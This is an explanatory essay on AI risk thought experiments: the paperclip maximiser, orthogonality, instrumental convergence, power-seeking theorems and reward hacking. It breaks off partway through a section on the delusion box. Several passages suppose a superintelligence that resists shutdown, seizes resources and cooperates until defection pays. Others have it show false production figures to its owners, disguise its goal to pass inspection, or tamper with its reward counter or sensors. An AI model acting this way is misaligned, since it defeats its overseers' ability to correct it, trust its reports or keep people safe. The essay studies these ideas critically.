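# Paperclip maximisers and satisficing: would a superintelligent optimiser settle for a proxy or transform the world?

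## The paperclip maximiser and the question it raises

The paperclip maximiser is a thought experiment about a machine far more capable than any human, whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. The machine turns the Earth, and then parts of space, into paperclip factories. The philosopher Nick Bostrom published the best-known version in 2003. People use it to argue that a very capable AI could destroy humanity without malice, because its goal takes no account of humans.

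A long-standing objection to the story is that a machine clever enough to take the planet apart is presumably clever enough to find an easier way to succeed. It could change the number on its own counter or reword its instructions, and then stop. The cognitive scientist Joscha Bach half-jokingly named a version of this the "Lebowski theorem". Whether the objection works depends on exactly what the machine is trying to achieve, a point most retellings omit.

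### Bostrom's version

*Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Bostrom, 2003) mentions paperclips in only two short passages. The paper discusses superintelligence, which Bostrom defines as any intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field, including social skills and general wisdom. The first passage is in a list of ways such a machine would differ from earlier technology. One difference is that it need not have humanlike motives. Its highest goal might be to serve humanity, and it might have no wish to free itself. It might equally have a single arbitrary goal, such as making as many paperclips as possible, and resist any attempt to change that goal.

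Later in the paper, Bostrom traced the scenario to a well-meaning team of programmers who make "a big mistake" in designing the goal system. The machine's top goal turns out to be making paperclips, and it converts the Earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories. Bostrom left out the steps in between, but a retelling in *Is Artificial Intelligence a Threat?*, on the website of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), fills in some of them. The machine collects clips, works out that it could get more if it were smarter, and improves its own algorithm. It then buys clips, steals them and perhaps turns the whole planet over to making them.

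The example supports two separate claims. The first is that great intelligence does not bring sensible goals with it, which Bostrom and others later called the orthogonality thesis. The Alignment Forum's *Orthogonality Thesis*, an entry in the wiki of an online forum for AI safety research, illustrates this with an alien who offers humanity a million dollars of new wealth for every paperclip. People would have no special difficulty working out how to make a great many, so any sufficiently clever mind could do the same reasoning. The humans in this example differ from the maximiser only in wanting the money rather than the paperclips. The second claim is that the damage comes from the means, since almost any open-ended goal gives a machine a use for more matter, energy and computing power.

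The paperclip maximiser is an illustration rather than a prediction. Bostrom described his paper as "a cartoonish sketch of a few selected ideas", and he has since said that he does not expect the scenario as such to happen. Paperclips suit the purpose because hardly anyone has feelings about them or would build a superintelligence to make them, which is not true of curing cancer or winning a war. Bostrom concluded that the overall risk from superintelligence seemed lowest if people built it as soon as possible, with great care, and gave it friendliness as its top goal.

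The story also does not require a stupid or over-literal machine. Bostrom thought that a superintelligence could help people work out what they really meant by a request. A paperclip maximiser could do that too, and could know that its programmers never wanted this outcome. That knowledge would not change its behaviour, because doing what its programmers wanted is not its goal.

### Squiggles and the Riemann hypothesis

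The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky mentioned a paperclip-making AI on a mailing list in March 2003, a few months before Bostrom presented his paper. He has since said that he had a different scenario in mind, in which nobody asks for paperclips. Developers train a system towards a more useful goal, but the training goes wrong in ways they cannot see, and the system ends up valuing a pattern that no one chose. The most efficient way to produce that pattern happens to be as a tiny molecule shaped roughly like a paperclip.

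This is now the reading in the wiki shared by the discussion sites LessWrong and the Alignment Forum. The Alignment Forum's *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly "Paperclip maximizer")* (2023) describes an AI that fills the universe with "paperclip-shaped-molecular-squiggles". Its editors distinguish an outer alignment failure, in which people give the AI the wrong goal, from an inner one, in which they give it one goal and its internal processes settle on another. They write that the paperclip story was meant to illustrate the inner kind, but many readers took it to illustrate the outer kind. Over the years, editors have also changed the entry's account of the story's origin, from Bostrom, to conversations between Bostrom and Yudkowsky, to Yudkowsky's mailing list post.

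This does not work as a correction of Bostrom, because he plainly blames the programmers' design. Keeping both stories is more useful, since they describe different ways a machine could acquire a worthless goal.

The squiggles are small because, if each copy of a pattern scores one point, an optimiser gets the most points from a given amount of matter by making each copy as small as it can be while still counting. Yudkowsky does not insist on this detail. He has said that giant mechanical clocks would do as well, so long as the result has no value even on a very generous view of what is valuable. Asked for a number, he guessed that perhaps one uncontrolled superintelligence in four would spend most of its resources on tiny squiggles, and allowed that he could be off by a factor of ten or a hundred. The factory is only an illustration, but some people do take the squiggles as a rough guess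 about the future.

In an older story of this kind, an AI is asked to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture that bears on how often prime numbers occur, and turns the Earth into computers to work on it. Most accounts credit the idea to Marvin Minsky, a co-founder of MIT's AI laboratory, although the Alignment Forum's *Riemann Hypothesis Catastrophe* says only that it was "possibly" his.

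In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), Yudkowsky considered two ways an AI might come to convert the whole solar system to find the proof. The AI might pursue the proof only to serve the people who asked for it, and fail to foresee that the conversion would kill them. He thought this unlikely, because a machine able to rebuild the solar system would be able to foresee their deaths. Or its builders might make the proof its one top-level goal, which he called "sheer gibbering stupidity". People who ask for a proof want someone to be there to hear it, and they would not kill six billion people to get it. The builders leave out these concerns when they turn something people want as a means into the machine's only goal.

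The hypothesis has since been proved using AI. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a proof that he had found with the company's model, Claude. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* reports that the proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can verify every step, and that independent mathematicians announced on 21 November that several proof-checkers had passed it. Minsky's example is therefore purely illustrative now. The proof is not evidence for or against his reasoning, which concerned a machine with no goal but to prove the hypothesis and the power to seize all the hardware it could use.

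### Goals, scores and wires

An agent, here, is anything that chooses actions for their effects. A final goal is something an agent pursues for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is something it pursues to help achieve a final goal. If a woman works overtime to pay for a flight to see her sister, the visit is her final goal and the overtime is an instrumental one. If her sister then sends her a ticket, she no longer has a reason to work late, but she still wants to go.

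A utility function is a rule that gives each possible outcome a number, higher for what the agent prefers. A diner might give an evening with curry 10, an evening with pasta 6 and going hungry 0. The numbers start to matter when the diner cannot be sure what will happen. Suppose that the curry house is shut half the time, and that anyone who finds it shut is too late to eat elsewhere, while the pasta place is always open. The expected utility of an action is the average utility of its possible outcomes, with each outcome weighted by its probability:

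EU(action) = sum over outcomes of P(outcome, given the action) × U(outcome)

Curry has an expected utility of 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5, and pasta has 6. A maximiser always picks the action with the highest expected utility, so this diner has pasta if those are the only choices, and would cross town for a dinner with a utility of 6.1 if the trip didn't reduce the diner's utility. For a paperclip maximiser, the utility of an outcome is the number of paperclips in it. It would choose a one per cent chance of a million clips (otherwise none) over a guaranteed thousand, because the gamble yields 10,000 clips on average.

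Reward is easy to confuse with utility. A utility function describes what the agent prefers, whereas a reward is a number that a training process or an environment sends to a learning system to mark how well it did. Giving a dog a biscuit for sitting makes it more likely to sit next time, but the dog may now care about sitting, its owner's approval or biscuits. Rewarding a machine likewise leaves open what the machine cares about.

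A proxy is a measurable stand-in for what the designer wants. Exam marks are a fairly good proxy for understanding until a school starts drilling its pupils on past papers. The Alignment Forum entry describes an AI that maximises smiles because its designers took them as a sign of happiness. It could rework every human face into a permanent smile, or cover the galaxy with tiny smiling faces. This machine would settle for a proxy and still ruin the world, because smiles are physical and it could always make more of them. Settling for a proxy would spare the world only if the machine could reach the proxy's maximum using few resources and changing only its immediate surroundings.

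Wireheading is the extreme case of such a short cut. The term comes from science fiction and recalls an experiment that the psychologists James Olds and Peter Milner published in 1954. They implanted electrodes in rats' brains and let the rats press a lever to switch on a weak electric current. When the electrode was in certain regions, notably the septal area, rats pressed the lever hundreds of times an hour, though it brought them neither food nor water. In later experiments by other researchers, some rats that had to choose between current and food during a short daily session chose the current and starved.

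For an AI, wireheading means taking direct control of its own reward or inputs instead of doing what they were meant to measure. The rats are good evidence that a learning creature with access to its own reward can come to prefer it to what it needs to survive. They are weaker evidence about a machine that plans, since a rat learns to press the lever by trial, without knowing what the lever does to its brain. The rats also kept pressing the lever rather than resting.

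### One factory, three possible targets

Suppose a company puts an AI in charge of a factory and instructs it to "maximise paperclips". A sensor over the conveyor belt detects each finished clip and adds one to a counter in the AI's memory. The instruction is stored in a file that the planning software reads before it compares plans.

The AI could be aiming at paperclips. This is a world goal, meaning a goal about things outside the agent. If such a system had the chance to write a trillion into its counter, it would compare the futures with and without the edit by the number of paperclips in each. The edit adds no paperclips and would spoil a measurement the AI needs to run the plant, so the AI has some reason to keep its counter accurate.

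The AI could instead be aiming for a high reading on the counter. That is a signal goal, a goal about what the agent receives or records. Clips then matter only because they raise the reading when they pass under the sensor, and there are easier ways to raise it. The AI could run one clip back and forth under the sensor, feed the sensor a recording of a busy conveyor belt, or write the largest number the memory will hold.

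The remaining target is the stored sentence. A system that aims to satisfy whatever the file contains could replace "maximise paperclips" with something it has already achieved, such as "make at least one paperclip". Bostrom gave an argument against this in the same 2003 paper. An agent judges its options by its current goals, so if its top goal is X, it has no reason to turn itself into something that wants Y if that would make X less likely. He limited the argument to machines with an explicit goal structure and a clearly identified top goal, and accepted that it need not apply to humans, who have competing drives. The argument also assumes that the goal is X and not "whatever the file says", which is the point in question for the factory AI.

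While the counter is accurate and the file is out of reach, all of these systems behave alike. Each keeps the machines running, because making clips is the only way it can achieve its goal. Their behaviour diverges once the AI can tamper with the sensor, the memory or the file, as a superintelligence presumably could. After years of good work on the factory floor, the owners would therefore still know very little about which system they had.

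Bostrom's story stipulates that the machine's goal is about the world, so tampering with the counter would not satisfy it. The objection does have force against the assumption that a programmer's mistake or a training process would produce a goal about paperclips rather than about a number or a sentence. Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* has a chapter on "malignant" failures, those that end in human extinction. *Superintelligence 12*, a reading guide to that chapter, contrasts them with the many failures in which the AI does not do much, and notes that a malignant failure requires enough success to produce an agent of unprecedented competence. Those who expect the factory AI to tamper with its counter are in effect predicting a harmless failure.

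If the AI is aiming at paperclips in the world, everything it could use to make more of them, including people, seems to be at risk. If it is aiming at the counter or the stored sentence, it seems able to give itself complete success in a moment and stop, which would make it useless to the company rather than lethal.

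## Why an unlimited goal leads to taking resources

A factory AI that aims at paperclips in the world has an obvious use for more steel, more electricity and more machines. It takes several further steps to reach the conclusion that such a machine would endanger people. Written out in full, the argument has five premises:

1. A machine can be extremely intelligent and still have the number of paperclips as its only final goal.
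2. The machine always picks the action with the highest expected utility.
3. More resources always serve the goal. However many clips exist, extra matter and energy would allow more, and each extra clip counts as much as the last.
4. The machine has a real chance of taking those resources, including the ones people depend on.
5. Nothing else in its utility function protects people strongly enough to outweigh the extra clips.

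Conclusion: the machine will try to take the resources, whatever happens to the people who need them.

Only the first and third premises involve paperclips, and many other goals would fit them just as well. People who worry about AI therefore usually make a broader claim, called instrumental convergence, that agents with very different final goals would pursue many of the same instrumental goals.

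### Can a very intelligent machine have a stupid goal?

The first premise is an instance of the orthogonality thesis, which holds that an agent's intelligence, whether great or small, places almost no limit in principle on what its final goal could be. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) made this more precise by defining intelligence as skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. He allowed a few exceptions, such as a very simple system, which may have no room for complicated goals, and a mind that urgently wants to be stupid, which might not stay intelligent for long.

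This narrow definition of intelligence allows the thesis to hold even if some goals are irrational. The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future pain as most people do, except when it will fall on a Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a twinge on Wednesday. Parfit thought this preference irrational, but the man could still be a brilliant planner. Bostrom applied the same reasoning to morality. Even if some moral facts would move anyone who fully understood them, a machine might plan superbly without being able to understand them fully.

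The orthogonality thesis is about what is possible, and Bostrom did not claim that it would be easy to give a superintelligence any goal one liked. He did think that a simple goal, such as counting the grains of sand on Boracay, would be easier to build in than humanlike values, but that is a separate claim about engineering that the thesis does not support.

In 2021 the philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon objected that the usual argument that AI threatens human survival uses "intelligence" in two senses. To escape human control, a machine would need general intelligence, which they took to include the ability to reflect on one's goals. The orthogonality thesis is plausible only for instrumental intelligence, the ability to achieve goals one already has. If the premises use the word in different senses, the argument is invalid.

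The mathematical statistician Olle Häggström replied in the same year that the argument holds despite the distinction. A machine can question its goals and consider others without being disposed to change them, since it would assess any alternative by the goals it has now. This reply is enough to save the premise, but Müller and Cannon's objection has more force against the assumption that real systems are likely to combine enormous ability with a goal as crude as paperclips.

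### What making paperclips requires

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro made the first detailed case for convergence. *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would have certain "drives", meaning tendencies that will be present unless explicitly counteracted. Omohundro gave the example of a chess robot in a conference talk on the paper, published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009). Unless it was designed very carefully, the robot would pursue its chess goal by stopping people from unplugging it, breaking into other machines to copy itself and stealing resources.

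Bostrom's 2012 paper lists five instrumental values that largely overlap with the earlier list: self-preservation, goal preservation, cognitive enhancement, better technology and more resources. He disliked the word "drive" because it suggests an urge. Most people have good instrumental reasons to file a tax return, but we wouldn't normally say they have a drive to do it. Every item on both lists can be derived from the goal of making paperclips, some more convincingly than others.

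Self-preservation is the simplest drive. A machine can't make clips once it is switched off, so it has a reason to stop people from switching it off. Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, remarked that his nine-year-old nephew had no trouble explaining this to his friends. The machine's goal only requires that something keep making clips, which need not be the same computer. *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) describes how a system could protect itself by making copies and spreading them out, so that losing one would matter less. Each copy would usually still protect itself, because it would be surer of its own commitment to the goal than of the others'.

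Bostrom's 2003 argument for keeping one's goal applies here too, although *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* disputes that instrumental rationality requires this.

Self-improvement helps a paperclip maximiser because its benefits last. An algorithm that runs the factory 1 per cent more efficiently yields extra clips in every later hour. A botched change could reduce output for just as long, so Omohundro expected such a machine to study itself closely first and to state its goal explicitly. He doubted that designers could prevent self-improvement by locking the machine out of its own code, because it would treat the lock as a problem to solve, perhaps by building a second machine without one.

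Bostrom was more cautious about this, because intelligence has drawbacks. The larva of the sea squirt swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently and then digests part of its own brain. A clip maker with reliable expert advisers might likewise do without some knowledge of its own. But Bostrom thought cognitive enhancement would be extremely valuable in the special case where a machine has a fairly unbounded goal and is in a position to become the first superintelligence.

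Omohundro also expected machines to make their preferences consistent. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis could drive in circles forever without ending up anywhere better. A clip maker with circular preferences among steel, wire and cash could lose all its clips to a trader who charged a few for each exchange. Omohundro concluded that a self-improving machine would remove every such weakness and become an expected-utility maximiser. But as Bostrom pointed out, an agent that does not expect to meet such a trader loses little by being somewhat inconsistent, and may save effort. The premise that the machine maximises expected utility is therefore better treated as an assumption than as a consequence of intelligence.

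Better technology turns the same steel into more clips, and Omohundro had this in mind too when he wrote of a drive to use resources efficiently. Resources themselves are most important to the argument. Clips are made of matter, and making them takes energy, space and time. Omohundro added that a machine has no built-in reason to care whom it hurts in getting these resources.

People accumulate wealth partly for status, but Bostrom rejected the idea that a machine would therefore want less than they do. A machine with mature technology could build a probe that travels to other planets and copies itself there, so a single launch might eventually bring in resources from much of the observable universe. Since this would take only one launch, even marginal gains would make it worthwhile. A machine that cared only about its home planet could still use the rest of the universe for planning computers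 and defences. Discounting the future wouldn't stop it either. The clips from a probe launched in 100 million years would be worth almost nothing today, but so would the resources needed to launch it.

Bostrom thought a machine with almost any final goal would often have reason to acquire unlimited resources and remove threats. He made exceptions for machines without such cheap technology and for those whose rivals have already taken the available resources. He added in a footnote, "Human beings might constitute potential threats; they certainly constitute physical resources."

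### A gamble with a billion paperclips

Numbers make it easier to see how much each premise contributes. Say that the factory AI has two plans. It can go on running the factory, which will yield 10⁹ paperclips (a billion) for certain. Or it can make a bid for control of the world's resources, which has a probability of 0.1 of yielding 10²⁰ paperclips and otherwise yields none. If utility is simply the number of clips, then:

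EU(factory) = 1 × 10⁹ = 10⁹

EU(bid) = 0.1 × 10²⁰ + 0.9 × 0 = 10¹⁹

The bid yields ten billion times as many clips in expectation, even though it fails nine times out of ten. A successful bid would also need relatively little matter, since 10²⁰ clips at one gram each would weigh about one sixty-millionth as much as the Earth.

The two plans are equally good when the probability of success is 10⁹ ÷ 10²⁰, or one in a hundred billion, and at any better odds the machine makes the bid. The argument therefore requires only a weak premise about the machine's ability. If its chances started above one in 100,000, people could make them a million times worse and it would still try.

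Changing how much each extra clip is worth makes a much bigger difference. The table compares three utility functions, where n is the number of clips.

| Utility of n clips | Factory | Bid | Choice | Probability of success at which the plans tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| n | 10⁹ | 10¹⁹ | Bid | 1 in 100 billion |
| Square root of n | about 32,000 | 10⁹ | Bid | about 1 in 316,000 |
| log₁₀(1 + n) | 9 | 2 | Factory | 0.45 |

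If utility is the square root of the number of clips, each extra clip is worth less than the one before, but the machine still makes the bid. If utility is the logarithm of that number, every tenfold increase in clips adds only about one unit of utility, so the machine keeps the factory running unless it has nearly an even chance of winning. A low enough ceiling on utility could also lead it to keep the factory running.

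Some concern for people would not necessarily stop the machine from making its bid. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne compare AIs to nation-states, which seek power but do not obliterate every competitor, in part because they may give at least modest weight to the welfare of foreigners. Suppose the machine values each human life as much as ten billion paperclips, and a successful bid would kill all eight billion people. The deaths would count as a loss of 8 × 10¹⁹ clips, leaving a net prize of 2 × 10¹⁹. A one-in-ten chance of that is worth 2 × 10¹⁸, and the machine still makes the bid.

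If the machine valued each life at thirteen billion clips, it would not go ahead, because the deaths would outweigh the gain. But it would go ahead if the gain rose to 10²¹ clips. The argument depends mainly on utility being linear in paperclips, meaning that each extra clip counts as much as the last. As long as that holds, enough clips would outweigh any fixed value the machine places on people. People would be safe from such a machine only if their welfare counted for more as the possible gain grew, or if the machine had a rule against harming them that no number of clips could override.

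The same reasoning implies that a dangerous machine might behave well for a long time. If waiting a year would raise its chance of success from 0.1 to 0.9, the delay would add 8 × 10¹⁹ clips on average, and the machine would run the factory perfectly in the meantime. Bostrom warned that a machine may stop cooperating with people as soon as cooperation is no longer the best way to reach its goal.

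### The power-seeking theorems

These calculations work only because the goal is known. If training leaves a system with a goal that nobody chose, as in the squiggle story, it helps to know which actions would best serve most possible goals. Several mathematicians and computer scientists have tried to prove that gaining power is one of them.

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) uses Markov decision processes, a standard model in machine learning. The model has a finite number of states and actions, and fixed probabilities that each action will lead from one state to another. A reward function assigns a number to every state. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and an optimal policy collects as much reward as possible over time. A discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count.

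Turner and colleagues define the power of a state as how well an agent starting there could do on average, over a range of reward functions:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) ÷ γ) × average of [V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here V* is the highest total discounted reward the agent can collect from state s onwards. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for s itself, because the agent has no control over where it starts. The fraction at the front keeps the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. Suppose every state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. A shutdown state, which the agent can never leave, has a power of 1/2, the average of one random draw. A state where the agent can either stay for good or move to one other state and stay there has a power of 2/3, the average of the higher of two draws.

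The theorems are about "most" reward functions, where "most" means most of the ways to assign the same set of rewards to different outcomes. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) illustrates this with a simplified game of Pac-Man. The game has three possible endings: a ghost kills the player at once, or the player survives to reach an apple or a cherry. Any three different rewards, such as 10, 5 and 0, can be assigned to these endings in six ways. Immediate death gets the 10 in two of them, and one of the fruits gets it in the other four. Most assignments therefore make it best to stay alive, because survival leads to two of the three endings.

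Turner and colleagues proved general versions of this. Roughly, if one action leads to possible futures that include a relabelled copy of those open after another action, then at least as many assignments of reward favour the first action as favour the second. They also proved that, for most reward functions, an agent maximising its long-run average reward would not settle in any particular state if it could settle in others. It would therefore tend to avoid shutdown.

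These results hold for optimal agents in finite, fully observable environments that have the necessary symmetry. They do not cover the step from staying switched on to taking things from people. Turner and colleagues conjecture that optimal agents would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others. They also acknowledge that counting every assignment equally ignores the fact that designers usually try to specify a good reward function.

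Turner and Tadepalli removed the assumption of optimality. Their theorem applies to any "retargetable" decision procedure. Suppose a procedure has adjustable settings, such as a reward function, and some settings lead it to choose an outcome from a small set A. The procedure is retargetable from A to a larger set B if swapping parts of those settings around makes it choose from B instead. If n separate swaps do this, at least n times as many settings lead to B as to A. A procedure that maximises reward can qualify, as can one that picks an outcome at random, but one that always presses the same button does not.

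Turner and Tadepalli illustrated the idea with the video game Montezuma's Revenge. A learning algorithm called DQN explores so poorly that it never leaves the first room, so no change of reward can retarget it to the rooms beyond. A stronger algorithm, Go-Explore, can find its way around and is probably much more retargetable. They speculated that AI systems in general become more retargetable as they become more capable, because people value a training method they can use for many different tasks. They listed cases where the results give no cause for concern, including a system whose goals are aligned with human interests and one whose decisions are not retargetable.

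### From useful power to disempowered people

The philosopher David Thorstad accepts the mathematics but argues in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) that it falls well short of showing that AI would disempower humanity. He separates three claims: that power would help with a wide range of goals, that many agents would therefore pursue power, and that many would pursue so much of it that humanity permanently lost control. The argument for catastrophe needs the third and strongest claim, which he thinks the theorems do not establish. Money, for example, would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law.

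One of his objections concerns how the theorems count states. Suppose a designer replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep. The agent can move freely within Dreamland but can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the same theorem implies that most reward functions favour entering it. Then either designers could make AI safe by telling it about Dreamland, or the number of available states is a poor guide to what an intelligent agent would do.

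Thorstad also doubts that we can learn much about a real agent by rearranging its preferences. Suppose he assigns a value of 1 to helping an old lady across the street and −100 to robbing her. Swapping the two numbers produces a robber, but it does not follow that he could easily have become one. Adding blackmail and murder to the list of things he could do to her would greatly increase the number of rearrangements that make him a criminal, without making him any more dangerous.

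These are good objections to using the theorems as a forecast, but they don't apply to the original paperclip maximiser. It would stay out of Dreamland because it couldn't make paperclips there, and it has none of Thorstad's scruples about the bank. Thorstad disagrees more deeply with the assumption that anyone would build such a machine. He uses the term "rapid swamping" for a case in which an agent could achieve so much of its goal that the gain outweighs the harm of disempowering humanity, as the paperclips did in the gamble above. He sees little reason to expect AI systems to be that badly misaligned, since language models already show considerable moral understanding. For example, when he told GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligence whose sole aim was to cure cancer quickly, it refused to give everyone tumours for the sake of research.

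That answer is weak evidence. It shows that the model could predict what people would object to, but a paperclip maximiser could predict that too. The answer also came from a chatbot with nothing at stake. Still, Thorstad is right that those who predict catastrophe bear the burden of proof, and that counting possible goals does not meet it.

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow tests convergence more directly. He supposes, for the sake of argument, that the desires of a superintelligence called Sia are drawn at random from all possible desires, and works out which choices Sia would probably make. He distinguishes what would be useful to have from what it is rational to pursue. Being a billionaire would help him, but he does not try to become one, because the attempt would take too much time and would probably fail. If Sia's only goal is to bring someone a quart of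 milk as soon as possible, stopping to gather resources would just delay the delivery.

Gallow proves that in a one-off decision between two options, Sia is as likely to prefer one as the other. In other situations, he finds three biases. Sia tends towards actions that leave less to chance, towards keeping its present desires in many simple cases, and towards choices that allow more choices later. The third bias can lead Sia to risk its own survival. Gallow describes a game in which Sia can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette and, if it survives, face the same choice again. Other things being equal, a randomly chosen Sia would probably pull the trigger, because many more plans begin that way. Gallow concludes that these biases give at best weak support to the idea that a superintelligence would be catastrophic by default.

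Gallow's result depends heavily on what counts as a random desire. He lets Sia care about anything, including which action it takes and whether it knows what will happen next, and most such desires have nothing to do with quantities. A machine that wants as much as possible of some physical thing, such as paperclips, is a special case, and its losses from seeking power are also measured in paperclips. In the gamble, a failed bid loses a billion of them, and the calculation already includes that loss. The milk errand is different because one quart is enough. Gallow's argument therefore makes it important to know how often real AI systems would acquire open-ended goals, which reasoning about all possible minds cannot settle.

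The philosopher Christian Tarsney accepts that earlier arguments were incomplete but thinks they are partly right. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), Tarsney also considers an agent with a randomly generated utility function, but one that ranks only final outcomes. A prospect is a set of probabilities for the possible outcomes, and one position gives the agent more power than another if it offers every prospect the other does and at least one more. Tarsney proves that such an agent is more likely than not to choose the more powerful position. If that position extends the agent's options in every direction, the agent is almost certain to choose it and would accept at least a small risk of a bad outcome to reach it.

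Survival usually fits this definition, because a living agent can generally do nothing and get the same outcome as if it had died. Money and computing power fit if they improve the agent's chances of achieving its goal, whatever that goal is. Tarsney admits that this assumption is an idealisation.

Tarsney also proves that no measure of power that agents tend to pursue can rank every pair of options. Most real choices open some possibilities and close others, so if the factory AI has to choose between buying a wire mill and keeping the cash, the theory may give no prediction unless we know the AI's goal. The theory predicts much more about agents with a good chance of absolute or near-absolute power, because an agent gives up nothing by taking power that lets it bring about any outcome. The bid for control in the example comes close to this. But even there the theory predicts only that the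 agent will want the power, which, as Thorstad points out, it could want in order to benefit humanity or save the whales.

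## Whether an agent would rewrite its goal or fake its score

Acquiring the world's resources looked worthwhile to the factory AI only because its score was the number of paperclips. If its score had been something it could change directly, such as a number in its own memory, it would have had little use for a planet's worth of steel. Joscha Bach stated this idea as a rule in a tongue-in-cheek tweet in 2018. According to his "Lebowski theorem", no superintelligent AI will "bother with a task that is harder than hacking its reward function". The name comes from the film *The Big Lebowski*, whose hero avoids exertion.

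Jason Kottke reported the tweet in his blog post *The Lebowski Theorem of Machine Superintelligence* and later added an older version of the idea, from Stanisław Lem's 1971 novel *The Futurological Congress*. In the novel, a clever machine compares the work of doing a task with that of getting out of it, and does whichever is easier. Some of Lem's computers pretend to be stupid so that people will leave them in peace.

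Bach's tweet was a joke, but it has a serious argument behind it. Turning the Earth into paperclips would take a long time, and people would try to stop it. A machine that could succeed anyway could presumably also edit its own memory, or bribe an engineer to give it an easier goal. Either would be quicker and less likely to fail. If every catastrophic plan has a harmless alternative that earns a perfect score sooner and more reliably, a good planner should choose the harmless one.

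Understanding that a number in a counter is not a paperclip would not necessarily stop a superintelligence from faking the count. Bostrom's machine could understand what its programmers wanted without caring about it, and another machine could be just as indifferent to what its counter was supposed to track.

Bach's defenders can also point to a tension in the usual warnings between the claim that it is hard to give a machine a goal that protects people and the assumption that programmers would manage to give it one that only real paperclips could satisfy. The tension is smaller than it looks, because the danger doesn't depend on the programmers getting the goal they wanted. A machine that valued squiggles or giant clocks would need matter too. How training might produce a goal about the outside world is a separate problem.

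### Three short cuts

"Hacking its reward function" could mean any of the factory AI's three shortcuts: rewriting the goal in its file, setting its counter or feeding its sensor a recording. Whether the AI would take any of them depends on its goal.

| Short cut | If the goal is as many paperclips as possible | If the goal is as high a counter reading as possible |
|---|---|---|
| Rewrite the stored goal | No: a machine with an easier goal would make fewer clips | No: a machine with another goal might let the reading fall |
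| Set the counter | No: this adds no clips | Yes |
| Feed the sensor false input | No: this adds no clips | Yes, if the counter itself is out of reach |

Even the machine that cares only about its counter has no reason to rewrite its goal. Its goal is already easy to achieve, and a different one might lead it to neglect the counter. Rewriting the goal would appeal to an agent with a much stranger aim, that of satisfying whatever goal it has at the time.

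The main reply to Bach is Bostrom's point that an agent judges a change to its goal by the goal it has now. Suppose the factory AI has made a million clips and could go on to make a billion. It could instead change its goal to "make at least one paperclip" and stop. Both futures would be perfect under the new goal, but the AI makes the choice using its current goal, under which stopping is worth 10⁶ and carrying on is worth 10⁹.

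Yudkowsky has made the same point with a thought experiment in which Gandhi is offered a pill that would make him want to murder people. Gandhi would refuse it, even if he might be content as a murderer, because he doesn't want anyone to die.

This reasoning has exceptions. If the factory's owners would switch the machine off after a bad month, a paperclip maximiser might well show them false production figures while keeping an accurate count for itself. If they inspected its goal and scrapped any machine that wanted unlimited paperclips, it might replace that goal with a more acceptable one that would still lead to plenty of clips. Gallow gives a purer case in *Instrumental Convergence?*. Sia's only goal is to press the left of two buttons as often as possible, but each press of that button makes her want to press the right one instead, and pressing the right one changes her back. She can't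 press the left button without losing her goal, so changing her goal is the best way to pursue it.

Tarsney therefore claims only that a rational paperclip maximiser will "by default" want to stop anyone from tampering with its final goals. The exceptions don't help Bach much, because in each of them the machine tampers with its goals to get more of what it already wants, and it never becomes idle.

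### What "bother" assumes

A maximiser avoids effort only if effort reduces its utility, so the word "bother", which suggests a reluctance to work, can mislead. People get tired and bored, and most of us will accept a slightly worse result to save ourselves a lot of trouble. If a maximiser's utility is just the number of paperclips, it would prefer a thousand years of hard work for 1,000,001 clips to a million clips straight away. It would avoid wasting energy only because it could use the energy to make more clips.

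A fixed penalty for effort, which designers could add to limit how much the machine does, would rule out small jobs but leave the most dangerous one worthwhile. Suppose the machine's utility is the number of clips minus one million for each day of work. It would turn down a ten-day job that produced 5 million clips, because the utility would be −5 million, but it would take one that produced 50 million, for a utility of 40 million. Spending a million days taking over the world would subtract 10¹² from its utility, which is trivial if the result is 10²⁰ clips.

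The difficulty of tampering matters to a machine that maximises its expected counter reading because an easier hack is more likely to work, not because it takes less effort. Suppose the counter can hold at most a trillion, honest work would bring it to a billion, and a failed attempt at tampering would leave it at zero. Tampering then gives the higher expected reading if its chance of success is above one in a thousand. Below that, the machine would keep making paperclips.

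A paperclip maximiser would also look for ways to use fewer resources. It might make clips from the thinnest wire that would still make a valid paperclip. But halving the resources needed for each clip would let it make twice as many from the same supply, and would give it no reason to stop sooner.

Bach's rule therefore holds for agents that want a signal and can get more of it by tampering than by working, but it does not follow from superintelligence alone.

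### The delusion box

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau worked out what several kinds of ideal agent would do if they could control their own inputs. They based these agents on AIXI, a mathematical model of a perfect learner. AIXI considers every computable environment that fits its experience so far, gives more weight to the simpler ones, and picks the action with the highest expected value. No real computer could run AIXI, but researchers can use it to study what an agent would do if its intelligence were not a limitation.

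Normally an agent acts and then receives an observation from the environment. Ring and Orseau put a device they called the delusion box between the environment and the agent. At each step the agent chooses an action and writes a program for the box. Every observation passes through that program before it reaches the agent. At first the program changes nothing, but the agent can rewrite it to show itself anything it likes.

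They considered four agents, which differ mainly in what they value:

- The reinforcement-learning agent wants reward, a number between 0 and 1 that arrives as part of each observation.
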